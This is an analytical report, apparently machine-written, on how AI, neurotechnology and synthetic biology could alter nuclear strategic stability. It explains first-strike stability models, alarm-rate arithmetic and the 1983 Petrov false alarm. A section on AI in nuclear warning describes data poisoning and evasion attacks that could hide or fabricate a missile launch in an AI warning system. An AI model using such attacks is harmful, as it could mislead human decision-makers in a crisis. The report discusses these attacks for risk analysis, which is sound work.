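# AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology: effects on strategic stability, and the forums that could assess them

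## Strategic stability and the three technologies

Strategic stability is the condition in which no state sees a decisive gain in striking first, escalating or racing to arm. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, and most people who use the phrase still have nuclear weapons in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI), neurotechnology and synthetic biology come from computing, medicine and industry, and none of them is a weapon in the way a missile is. Each could still affect the nuclear balance by changing what a government can see, how long it has to decide, or whether it can tell who attacked it.

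### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that outweighs the attacker's gain. During the Cold War, the United States sought to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening nuclear retaliation. Such a threat is worthless if the attacker can first destroy the means of carrying it out, so deterrence depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine that no enemy can find provides this capability. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces, such as missile silos, rather than cities, in order to limit retaliation. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. They include the satellite that detects a missile's exhaust plume and the line that carries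 a president's order.

Crisis stability, the short-term side of strategic stability, concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation. Parking bombers wing to wing on one airfield reduces crisis stability, because the enemy can destroy them by striking first and their owner can prevent that by using them first. Arms race stability, the long-term side, concerns the incentive to build more or newer weapons in peacetime. It suffers when one side's missile interceptors prompt the other to build enough missiles to overwhelm them. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs, 2022) describes crisis stability as a matter of patience, with states remaining calm while they believe they could still retaliate later. When they lose that belief, they must choose between using their weapons now and risking their loss.

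Crisis stability can fail even if nobody wants war. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) defines the term to include resistance to mistaken escalation, whether the mistake comes from false information or a breakdown in command.

### From surprise attack to the 1990 joint statement

In the early 1950s analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, found that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on its overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the work, concluded that deterrence was far from automatic and depended on how much of the force would survive such an attack.

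The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the rest of the logic in 1958. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot. But the householder may think that the burglar is about to, and may suspect that the burglar thinks the same of him, and so on, until the fear of being shot first is reason enough to shoot. Good intentions do little to prevent this. Between states, the advantage of striking first disappears when each side's forces can survive a first strike. A state therefore has an interest in the safety of its enemy's retaliatory weapons. This conclusion seems odd, but the whole theory of arms control rests on it.

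Governments were slower to agree. Experts from East and West met in Geneva in late 1958 to discuss safeguards against surprise attack, but the talks produced no result. Schelling and Morton Halperin later chose a broad definition of arms control, which Chyba quotes: any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This definition covers hotlines as well as cuts in warheads.

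The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a meaning for "strategic stability" at the Washington summit on 1 June 1990, a date recorded in the United Nations' *Letter dated 90/06/19 from the representative* (1990). Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, now available from The American Presidency Project. The statement gives the term meaning by describing the agreements the two governments would seek, without formally defining it. These agreements would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set an appropriate relationship between strategic offence and defence. The governments also undertook to reduce the concentration of warheads on each missile, with particular attention to heavy missiles and land-based missiles carrying several independently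 aimed warheads (MIRVs).

Concentrating warheads on one missile matters because it can let an attacker destroy more warheads than it uses. Suppose a silo holds one missile with ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying it. The attacker uses two warheads to remove ten. If the missile carries only one warhead, the attacker uses two to remove one. Chyba points out that the same MIRVs on a hidden submarine do not create this incentive to attack, though they may still add to an adversary's fear of an overwhelming first strike. A technology's effect on stability therefore depends largely on where a state puts it and on what its rival deploys.

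In the 1990 text, Bush and Gorbachev also promised measures against nuclear war arising from "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough". So even the narrowest official use of the term "strategic stability" took account of new technology from the start.

### A contested term

Chyba concedes that every definition of strategic stability is contested, and he chooses a narrow one, in which states do not escalate to nuclear use, deliberately or by mistake, and have reason to avoid arms races. He sets aside the wider usage, in which strategic stability means a security environment where states are not tempted to go to war at all. The narrow definition has the advantage that analysts can roughly estimate how many warheads would survive a given attack.

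The case for widening the definition of strategic stability is that nuclear forces are no longer separate from other military forces. Wan, in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, argues that states should revisit the definition now that fighting crosses land, space and computer networks. In his best example, from June 2025, Ukrainian drones carrying conventional weapons struck Russian bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. He suggests that the result could have been catastrophic if Russia had seen the raid as a Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Wan puts the damage at more than 40 strategic bombers, whereas Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write of "several" damaged aircraft and estimate that the fleet shrank from about 67 to about 60. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear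 weapons, so the episode shows that a conventional attack could lead to nuclear escalation, but not how likely that is.

Cyber and space attacks can be hard to interpret. A state that discovers an intruder in its command network may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for a first strike. Van Hooft and colleagues argue that an attack on sensors and communications shared by conventional and nuclear forces could look like the start of a nuclear war, even if it was meant to win a conventional battle.

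American nuclear doctrine already addresses biological attack. According to Chyba, the Obama administration gave advanced biological weapons as one important reason for declining to say that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. The first Trump administration's review also linked highly lethal biological weapons to nuclear posture.

If the broad reading is taken too far, though, every serious dispute counts as a threat to strategic stability, and the term is no longer useful. A cyber intrusion, a satellite attack or an epidemic should count only if it changes some state's reasons to strike first, escalate or arm.

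Officials use the term more loosely. American usage in the joint texts stays close to nuclear forces. In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (1994), Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin tied the phrase to smaller arsenals and to missiles no longer aimed at each other's countries. Russia and China regularly use the term in their own diplomacy. They issued the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) on what they call global strategic stability, and their diplomats consulted on it again on 3 February 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Hold a New Round of Consultation on Strategic Stability* (2026).

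China and Russia object mainly to missile defence. In May 2026, the two governments called President Trump's planned Golden Dome shield "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*). Their objection is quite orthodox. A shield that could not stop a full Chinese attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The 1990 statement covered the relation between offence and defence for this kind of reason.

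Beijing uses the term "strategic stability" more loosely with Washington. Days before that complaint, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on "strategic stability" at a summit in Beijing, but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, argues that the two governments define it differently. The Chinese commentaries translated in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* are about "constructive strategic stability", a calmer overall relationship that would give China time and room to develop. Warhead survivability is at most a small part of that. The three leaders affirmed strategic stability at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, again without defining it, in a declaration published in full by Interfax in *Текст* (2026).

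### The three technologies

AI is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite image or writing a computer program. Armed forces already use it. Wan cites reports that Israel used AI decision-support systems (software that sorts information or proposes options to a human who decides) to inform its targeting in Gaza. Secrecy makes AI's use in nuclear forces harder to judge. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, but the roles they describe are mundane: predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring. According to them, the prevailing assumption is that states have kept AI out of launch authority, targeting and crisis decisions. As far as anyone outside government can tell, no reliable AI system for finding hidden submarines or mobile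 missiles exists yet.

Neurotechnology covers devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity. For decades, surgeons have fitted cochlear implants, as well as electrodes that calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain signals into machine commands or send signals to the brain, are less mature. Paralysed volunteers have moved cursors and robotic arms with implanted BCIs, mostly in clinical trials. A panel at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss institute, reported in *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security* that some companies already monitor employees' performance or emotional state with such devices. The panel thought a neurotechnology revolution was likely and warned of hacking, but gave no military example.

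Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes or organisms for a chosen purpose. Manufacturers already use engineered microbes to make chemicals that once came from petroleum, and gene editing is a routine laboratory technique. Designing wholly new genomes and organisms is still mostly confined to research. According to the GCSP panel, new biological tools combined with predictive AI make it easier for a malicious person without extensive expertise to engineer a pathogen. How much easier is disputed, because growing, testing and delivering a pathogen require practical skills that a computer alone cannot provide.

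Strategists have paid these fields unequal attention. Van Hooft and colleagues assessed how ten technologies affect strategic stability, including AI but not neurotechnology or synthetic biology. Chyba names AI and biotechnology among the enabling technologies that matter, but not neurotechnology.

### Why an enabling technology is hard to count

All three technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment serve civilian and military ends. They are also what Chyba calls enabling technologies, which are not weapons themselves but affect many areas of military and intelligence practice. A missile, by contrast, needs a silo, a truck or a submarine, all of which satellites can photograph, at least when the submarine is in port. Its makers have to test it where others can watch. Inspectors can visit a base and compare the declared number of missiles with what they find.

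No comparable object exists for an AI model or a DNA sequence. Anyone with a copy can make another, and a government's progress may remain invisible until it uses the result. Chyba thinks this invisibility is destabilising, because a state that cannot see what its rival has will plan for the worst. He calls formal arms control of biotechnology "fanciful" because its cost has fallen so fast and companies have so much to gain from it. A technology may also change faster than diplomats can respond. Few descriptions of AI stay accurate for two years, whereas New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, was in force for fifteen.

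Not every state or group will necessarily obtain all of these technologies. Van Hooft and colleagues rated each technology for how easily states could produce it and how readily it would spread. For strategically important uses, they rated both AI and hypersonic missiles low on ease of production. On spread, they rated AI medium, hypersonic missiles low and cyber weapons high. AI has advanced a long way since 2022, so its rating for ease of production may already be out of date. Prohibition could also work in principle, because a treaty can forbid a purpose without restricting the science, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. However, that convention has no inspectors, and a ban that nobody can check does little to reassure a state that fears others will break it.

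### The nuclear balance in 2026

These questions arise at a bad time for arms control. New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) recounts that the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, after a single five-year extension. The treaty had already weakened by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) notes that inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry still left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

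Attempts to fill the gap have come to little so far. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the central limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no answer before the deadline (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Washington wants China in any such treaty, and China refuses. A senior State Department official flatly denied press reports of a quiet understanding to keep to the old limits, RFE/RL reported on 17 February. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds for saying that arms control dialogue would resume (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления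 диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

SIPRI's estimates for January 2026, from Kristensen and Korda, are as follows.

| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Stockpile a year earlier | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 4,309 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 600 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
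| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 9,614 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Usable stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads. Most of that rise is Russian, and SIPRI attributes the Russian change largely to a reassessment of its own earlier figures. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40 or so. Roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The expiry of New START also ended the official declarations that analysts used to check such numbers.

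China's build-up is the largest change. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes its arsenal as the fastest-growing in the world. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads to put on them. Even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either rival's present stockpile. The US Defense Department believes that China is also building a system to detect incoming missiles and fire back before they land. Kristensen and Korda read the combination of silos, a few deployed warheads and early warning as an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability, and Beijing reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first in November 2025. For Washington, the same silos are a reason to deploy more warheads. A step that strengthens one state's ability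 to retaliate can thus weaken arms race stability, even without new technology.

AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology could affect a strategic balance that is already shifting, with fewer inspections and less shared information than at any time in decades. The GCSP panel observed in 2024 that arms control has no dedicated forum for the three fields. This report examines how they could upset the balance and who could assess that risk.

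## How a new technology changes the incentive to strike or to arm

A leader who fears an attack during a crisis can strike first or wait. Striking first leads to a loss of L1, the damage from whatever the enemy can still fire back. Waiting leads to no loss if the enemy does not attack, but to a loss of L2, usually larger than L1, if it does. If the leader estimates the probability of an enemy attack as p, the expected loss from waiting is p × L2. Striking first then appears less damaging when L1 < p × L2, or equivalently when p > L1/L2.

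Suppose a country would suffer 80 units of damage if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did. If waiting causes no damage unless the enemy attacks, striking first reduces expected damage only when the chance of an enemy attack is above 0.8, and few crises would persuade a leader that an attack was that likely. Now suppose a new sensor lets the country's forces find and destroy many of the enemy's missiles before launch, which cuts the damage from striking first to 40. The threshold drops to 0.4. A leader who put the chance of attack at 0.5 would have waited before and would now strike, even though the enemy's behavior hasn't changed.

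The incentive to strike first depends more on the gap between a country's losses if it strikes first and its losses if it is struck first than on the size of either. If both sides hide their missiles so well that a first strike would achieve nothing, the two losses are equal. War could still ruin both countries, but neither could reduce its losses by starting one, even if it were certain the other was about to attack.

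### The first-strike stability index

The enemy makes the same calculation with its own L1 and L2. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, thought that Cold War deterrence theory neglected this. The usual method compared the Soviet Union's losses from attacking with its losses from staying at peace, which were zero, so an attack always looked foolish. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), Kent argues that a leader in a crisis instead compares attacking with waiting. The expected loss from waiting is the loss from going second multiplied by the probability of having to do so, which is the p × L2 above. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) applied this comparison to the superpowers' forces, and RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (Kent and Thaler, 1989) turned it into an index.

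For two states A and B, the index is a product of two ratios:

(A's cost of going first ÷ A's cost of going second) × (B's cost of going first ÷ B's cost of going second)

Each ratio is that side's L1/L2, so the index is the product of the two strike thresholds. It runs from 0, where at least one side could attack at no cost, to 1, where neither side would gain by going first. Kent defined a side's cost as the damage it suffers plus 0.3 times the damage it fails to inflict, both measured as shares of what each country values. If each side destroys 70 per cent of what the other values, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. Kent chose the weight of 0.3 himself, reasoning that leaders care more about limiting their own losses than about inflicting losses on the other side.

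The damage a country would suffer in retaliation for a first strike depends on how many of the other side's missiles survive. Suppose that whichever of two countries, A and B, strikes first would destroy 90 per cent of the other and lose 60 per cent of itself to retaliation. If A then acquires a way to destroy most of B's missiles on the ground, B's retaliation would destroy only 20 per cent of A.

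| | Before | After A's new capability |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost of going first | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| A's cost of going second | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| A's ratio | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| B's cost of going first | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| B's cost of going second | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| B's ratio | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Index | 0.38 | 0.12 |

B's weapons have not changed, but B now has more reason to strike first because it could do less damage if it waited. B can also see that A's threshold has fallen from 0.62 to 0.23, so it will raise its estimate of p. A will expect this, and each side's fear will increase the other's, as in Schelling's example of the burglar.

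A state with little to gain from striking can still give its opponent a strong incentive to strike first. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, models this. In one case, a state would reduce its own cost very little by striking, but the strike would nearly double its opponent's cost, from 0.38 to 0.73, so the opponent strikes first.

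Some of Kent's results are counterintuitive. Sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert raises the index because it makes those forces harder to destroy, even though it looks like preparation for war. Arms cuts can lower the index, for instance if they ban mobile missiles or reduce the number of submarines at sea.

Partial missile defence can also increase the incentive to strike first. In one of Kent's hypothetical cases, each superpower can intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 warheads accurate enough to destroy silos, 1,200 get through. The United States has 3,800 warheads left, and Soviet defences stop them all. If the United States strikes first, none of its 1,500 silo-destroying warheads gets through, and 3,200 Soviet warheads reach America in reply. The Soviet Union therefore escapes missile attack only if it starts the war. Kent and Thaler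 (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences generally erode first-strike stability when superpowers compete. In Kent's memoir, the index of first-strike stability is worst at intermediate levels of defence. Near-total defence on both sides would be fairly stable, if it could be achieved.

Kent normally used the index to compare one set of forces with another, which is the safest way to use it. A value of 0.2 could mean that both sides feel moderate pressure to strike, or that one side feels strong pressure and the other none.

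### Attacking now for fear of decline later

Even a state that does not fear an attack within hours or days may attack because it expects to be weaker in a few years. This is called preventive war. Bargaining may fail to avert it because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The political scientist James Fearon explained this "commitment problem" in 1995, and Robert Powell later developed the argument.

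Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would settle the matter for good, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. One state would win today with probability 0.7, but it expects its rival's new technology to cut that probability to 0.4. Fighting now is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it. Once the rival has the technology, it could expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it would never concede more than the remaining 50. The declining state can therefore expect 60 if it attacks now and at most 50 if it waits.

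If its chance of winning were going to slip only to 0.6, the rival could expect just 30 from a war and might concede up to 70, which leaves room for a peaceful deal. The dividing line is a shift of 20 points, equal to the combined cost of the war. Both states would gain if the rising one could bind itself, but no court exists to hold it to its word. (The example leaves out concessions that the rival could make today, which might buy off a modest decline.)

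Nuclear retaliation changes this result. If war would inflict losses of 60 on each side instead of 10, the combined losses of 120 would exceed the value of the whole territory, and no shift in power could justify an attack over it. A preventive attack would then appeal mainly to a state that thinks it can still escape serious retaliation, or that expects to lose much more than territory by waiting. Fears of a preventive attack over AI usually depend on one of these conditions.

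### The security dilemma and secrecy

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the security dilemma as a cycle in which one nation's defensive improvement looks like a threat to another, which arms in response. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Dual-use technology often makes the two hard to distinguish. For example, a satellite network that watches for forest fires may also be able to track trucks carrying missiles.

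The kind of secrecy that worries Chyba does harm even when it hides a failed project. Suppose a government knows that its rival is developing a system to track mobile missiles. The rival's strike threshold is 0.4 if the system works and 0.8 if it does not. A rival whose system failed would find that hard to prove, while one whose system works has good reason to keep quiet, because the government could defeat it by moving its missiles differently. Since the government learns nothing in either case, it will plan for 0.4 if it is cautious. It may build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner.

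Secrecy about where retaliatory forces are helps stability. Kent's team found that some forms of cheating on arms control treaties could improve first-strike stability, because an enemy cannot target extra missiles whose location it does not know. This result rather shocked the team, which chose not to emphasise it. Secrecy about the means of finding retaliatory forces harms stability, so inspectors who want to reassure both sides have to reveal those means without revealing where the forces are.

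### Five routes to instability

These models point to five ways a technology can change the incentive to strike or to arm: through the survivability of forces, the quality of warning and decision, attribution, expected shifts in power, and new means of coercion. Each can also be stabilising.

Survivability changes L1 and L2 directly, so it is the easiest to judge, provided that new weapons are compared with those the rival already faces. Submarine-launched warheads already leave little time to react. Chyba cites the Chinese specialist Li Bin's estimate that one takes only fourteen minutes to travel 4,000 kilometres. Many analysts worry that hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound, leave less time, but a glider that takes as long as the warhead adds little through speed alone. Its manoeuvres may, however, hide its target until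 the last few minutes.

Warning and decision affect p, which is only an estimate. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that decisions, rather than accidents, cause war. A false alarm leads to war only if it pushes p above the threshold, so governments can reduce the danger by improving their sensors or by protecting their forces well enough that they can wait. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) lists four pathways to nuclear escalation, all of which involve this estimate or the decision that follows from it. Three are conventional or cyber operations that a victim could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack: swarms of autonomous weapons, salvos of hypersonic missiles, and intrusions into warning and command networks. The fourth is military dependence on AI that recommends an extreme response to an ambiguous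 signal.

Chyba notes that replacing a destroyed warning satellite within hours would do little to reassure a government that fears a missile attack lasting thirty minutes.

Whether an attacker expects retaliation depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Suppose an attacker would gain 40 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the chance of being identified is 90 per cent, the expected loss of 90 exceeds the gain and deters the attack, but at 30 per cent the expected loss is only 30, so the attacker goes ahead. Victims can trace missiles to their source, but they might not be able to trace some biological and cyber attacks. Chyba adds that the victim may retaliate anyway, on grounds other than forensic evidence. It might even retaliate against the wrong country, particularly if the attacker has planted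 false clues.

States decide whether to arm or strike partly on forecasts of how a technology will shift the balance of power. A technology that never performs as promised can still start an arms race, or even a preventive attack, if a rival expects it to work. Exaggerated claims about a new weapon can therefore be dangerous, and credible evidence that a programme is going slowly can help both sides.

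New means of coercion undermine the assumption that a state loses nothing by waiting. A state might threaten to shut down a rival's power grid or release a disease unless the rival gives way. If giving way means a loss of W, the rival's strike threshold becomes (L1 − W)/(L2 − W). With L1 at 80 and L2 at 100, a W of 20 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.75, and a W of 60 lowers it to 0.5. The effect on nuclear stability is therefore small for minor coercion and large for coercion that threatens a state's survival.

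### What the models leave out

All of this assumes that leaders weigh costs and probabilities sensibly. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, warned that first-strike decisions can be highly nonrational. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, argue that emerging technologies also call the assumption of rationality into question. Kent limited his index to the structure and posture of nuclear forces. He thought that stress, ambiguous information and misread intentions also caused instability in a crisis, but did not believe anyone could quantify them.

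How each side weighs the consequences of a strike is also uncertain. Canavan's results depend on how much each side wants to damage the other, which satellites cannot observe. When he halved that preference for both sides, forces that had been stable only under certain conditions became stable however willing either side was to strike first.

Canavan also doubts that a cost ratio is the right measure, since nobody plans to strike second. He instead compares the cost of striking first with the cost of doing nothing. For two equal forces, the ratio worsens steadily as each side puts more than one warhead on its vulnerable missiles, but in his model neither side has a reason to strike until the number reaches about 3.5. Even above that number, uncertainty about who would strike first can discourage both sides from a confrontation. At five warheads per missile, neither side wants one if its chance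 of striking first is between 12 and 88 per cent. A technology that made one side confident of striking first would remove this restraint.

Powell objects that a state under threat can also back down. In the analysis that Canavan quotes, he argues that a general nuclear war would be so horrible that a state would rather submit than start one, even if it were sure of striking first. His game is then completely stable despite the advantage of going first. Canavan replies that this holds for wars of extinction, but that a limited strike on military targets could leave a state better off than submission would. Powell accepts that different payoffs would restore the older logic. Which argument applies therefore depends on whether leaders believe that a nuclear war could stay limited. No one has tested that belief, and a technology that encouraged it would be dangerous even if the belief were false.

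Real crises may also involve more than two players. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the analysis to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. China's growing missile force prompted Canavan's three-sided case, although he declined to identify the sides with countries. In his model, the strongest state commits about 45 per cent of its weapons against the weakest even when the weakest has only about 300, because he assumes that the weakest has just as many targets worth hitting. The strong state has reason to strike the weak one while it can, which gives the weak one reason to strike first. When one state buys a capability to use against a second, it can therefore also alarm a third.

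### Technology or politics

Many strategists regard technology as secondary. American planners do not worry about British submarines, which could destroy dozens of American cities, because they put the chance of a British attack at practically zero. The early Cold War also counts against technological determinism, since the United States held a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union through the 1950s and did not use it to attack. The same invention can also have different effects depending on which country uses it. Chyba gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which Britain introduced in 1917 but long treated as a scout for its battleships, while Japan and the United States built their naval strategy around it. Even Klare, who wants controls on new weapons, says that their risk cannot be separated from the rivalry among China, Russia and the United States.

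The criticism is right about p, which depends mostly on politics. Technology has more influence on L1 and L2, and the decision to strike depends on all three. A fall in the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 makes no practical difference between friendly governments, but it could decide the outcome of a crisis between two that already think war is possible. Politics and technology are also not fully separate, since a rival's new counterforce capability is a reason to suspect its intentions. Relations can worsen within months, while a government may need a decade or more to replace a vulnerable missile force.

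Kent thought that governments should at least ensure that their own nuclear posture did not push a crisis into war. He had limited success in persuading them. When he showed his map of the index to an official of the American missile defence programme, the official pointed to a spot near the lowest stability and said his programme was aiming for it.

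## AI in nuclear warning and decision-making

AI could help or harm at every step from detecting a possible missile attack to ordering a response. Satellites and radars pick up signals, and a command centre combines them into a single picture, a process engineers call fusion. Officers assess whether the picture shows an attack, planners offer options, the leader decides, and the order goes out to the forces. A missile fired from another continent takes about thirty minutes to arrive, so all these steps must take less time than that.

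AI seems to have changed little in nuclear forces so far. In a 2026 interview with the online national-security magazine War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers. The Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and it used AI for the first two in recent operations in Iran. Kristensen and Korda likewise describe mundane uses in NC3, such as predicting maintenance. Much is secret, particularly in Russia and China, so most of the evidence about AI in nuclear decisions comes from calculations, simulations and surveys.

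### Sensors and fusion

AI could distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from a forest fire or a civilian space launch faster than a person can. It could also match a satellite's detection to a radar track. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to rely on machine learning for either task.

Machine-learning software for nuclear warning has few relevant examples to learn from. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers have to train the software on missile tests and simulations. A real attack might look different from these, and so might a harmless event that nobody thought to include. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds that the reasoning of machine-learning systems is particularly opaque, which could lead to errors that older software with hand-written rules would avoid.

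An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Arif (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial AI*, distinguishes poisoning, which plants bad data while the system is being trained, from evasion, which feeds a deceptive input to the trained system. Evasion might hide a real launch from a warning system or make it report one that never happened. According to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems*, these attacks often take less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training the target system, and making a system more robust frequently reduces its performance.

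RAND Europe published two studies on AI, command and strategic stability for the British Foreign Office on 29 September 2026. One of them, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), argues that research on military AI has mostly considered systems that work and has neglected what happens when somebody disrupts them. It connects such attacks to credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. Trust may be the hardest of these to repair, because a government that finds poisoned data in its warning software can't be sure which of its earlier assessments were sound. It may also have to make its next assessment before it finds out.

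### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once a day, and an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 checks. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks, or about once in three years.

Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a system might detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of checks made when there is no attack. If 100 out of 10 million checks coincide with an attack, the system will produce 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Any given alarm therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

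Multiplying odds gives the same answer. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so it raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. A second alarm from an independent system multiplies the odds by 990 again, raising the chance of an attack to about 91 per cent. The leader in the earlier example, who would strike only if the chance of attack exceeded 80 per cent, would wait after one alarm and might launch after two.

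The calculation holds only if the two alarms are independent. If a satellite and a radar send their data through the same AI model, a flaw in that model can make it misread both. A false alarm from one is then much more likely to be accompanied by a false alarm from the other.

| Chance that a false first alarm brings a false second one | Chance of a real attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent systems) | 91% |
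| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% (the model always repeats its error) | 1% |

If the model always repeats its error, the second alarm adds no information. An officer who sees two alarms can't tell which row of the table applies, and the engineers may not know either, because they can't measure a shared flaw until they find it. Fusion software can therefore weaken a warning system even if it makes each sensor more accurate.

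### Assessment and the 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from him could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. But his superiors could have shared his doubts, so nobody knows how close the episode came to war.

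Petrov later explained that the satellites showed only five missiles, and that ground radar, an independent source, had not confirmed them. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more missiles, an expectation the warning system did not take into account. Modern data-fusion software could have combined the satellite and radar data into one confidence score, and he might never have noticed that they disagreed.

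Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer too much. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position will simply believe the machine. In the arithmetic above, a human check works like a second sensor, and it helps only to the extent that the person judges independently of the software. An officer who approves nearly everything the software flags is in the bottom row of the table. A person in the chain is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it seems. An officer who has seen several false alarms may also make the opposite error and dismiss a real one. Petrov's case can't show which error is more common, since it is a single case, and one that became famous because he was right.

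Officers also consider world events, and forged media could mislead them about those events. AI can now produce a convincing video of a president announcing a strike, or of an explosion in a city. Suppose that, before any alarm, such a forgery released during a tense week persuades an officer that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A single alarm from the same sensors would then imply about a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent, though neither the forgery nor the false alarm would have been very worrying alone. A real crisis raises the officer's initial estimate in the same way, so false alarms are most dangerous when relations are already bad.

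### Options: language models in simulated crises

Once officers believe an attack may be coming, planners have to give the leader options for responding. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could draft or compare those options. No government has said that it uses these models for nuclear planning, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. A model could still influence the human's decision through which options it presents. Several research teams have therefore tested how language models behave in invented crises.

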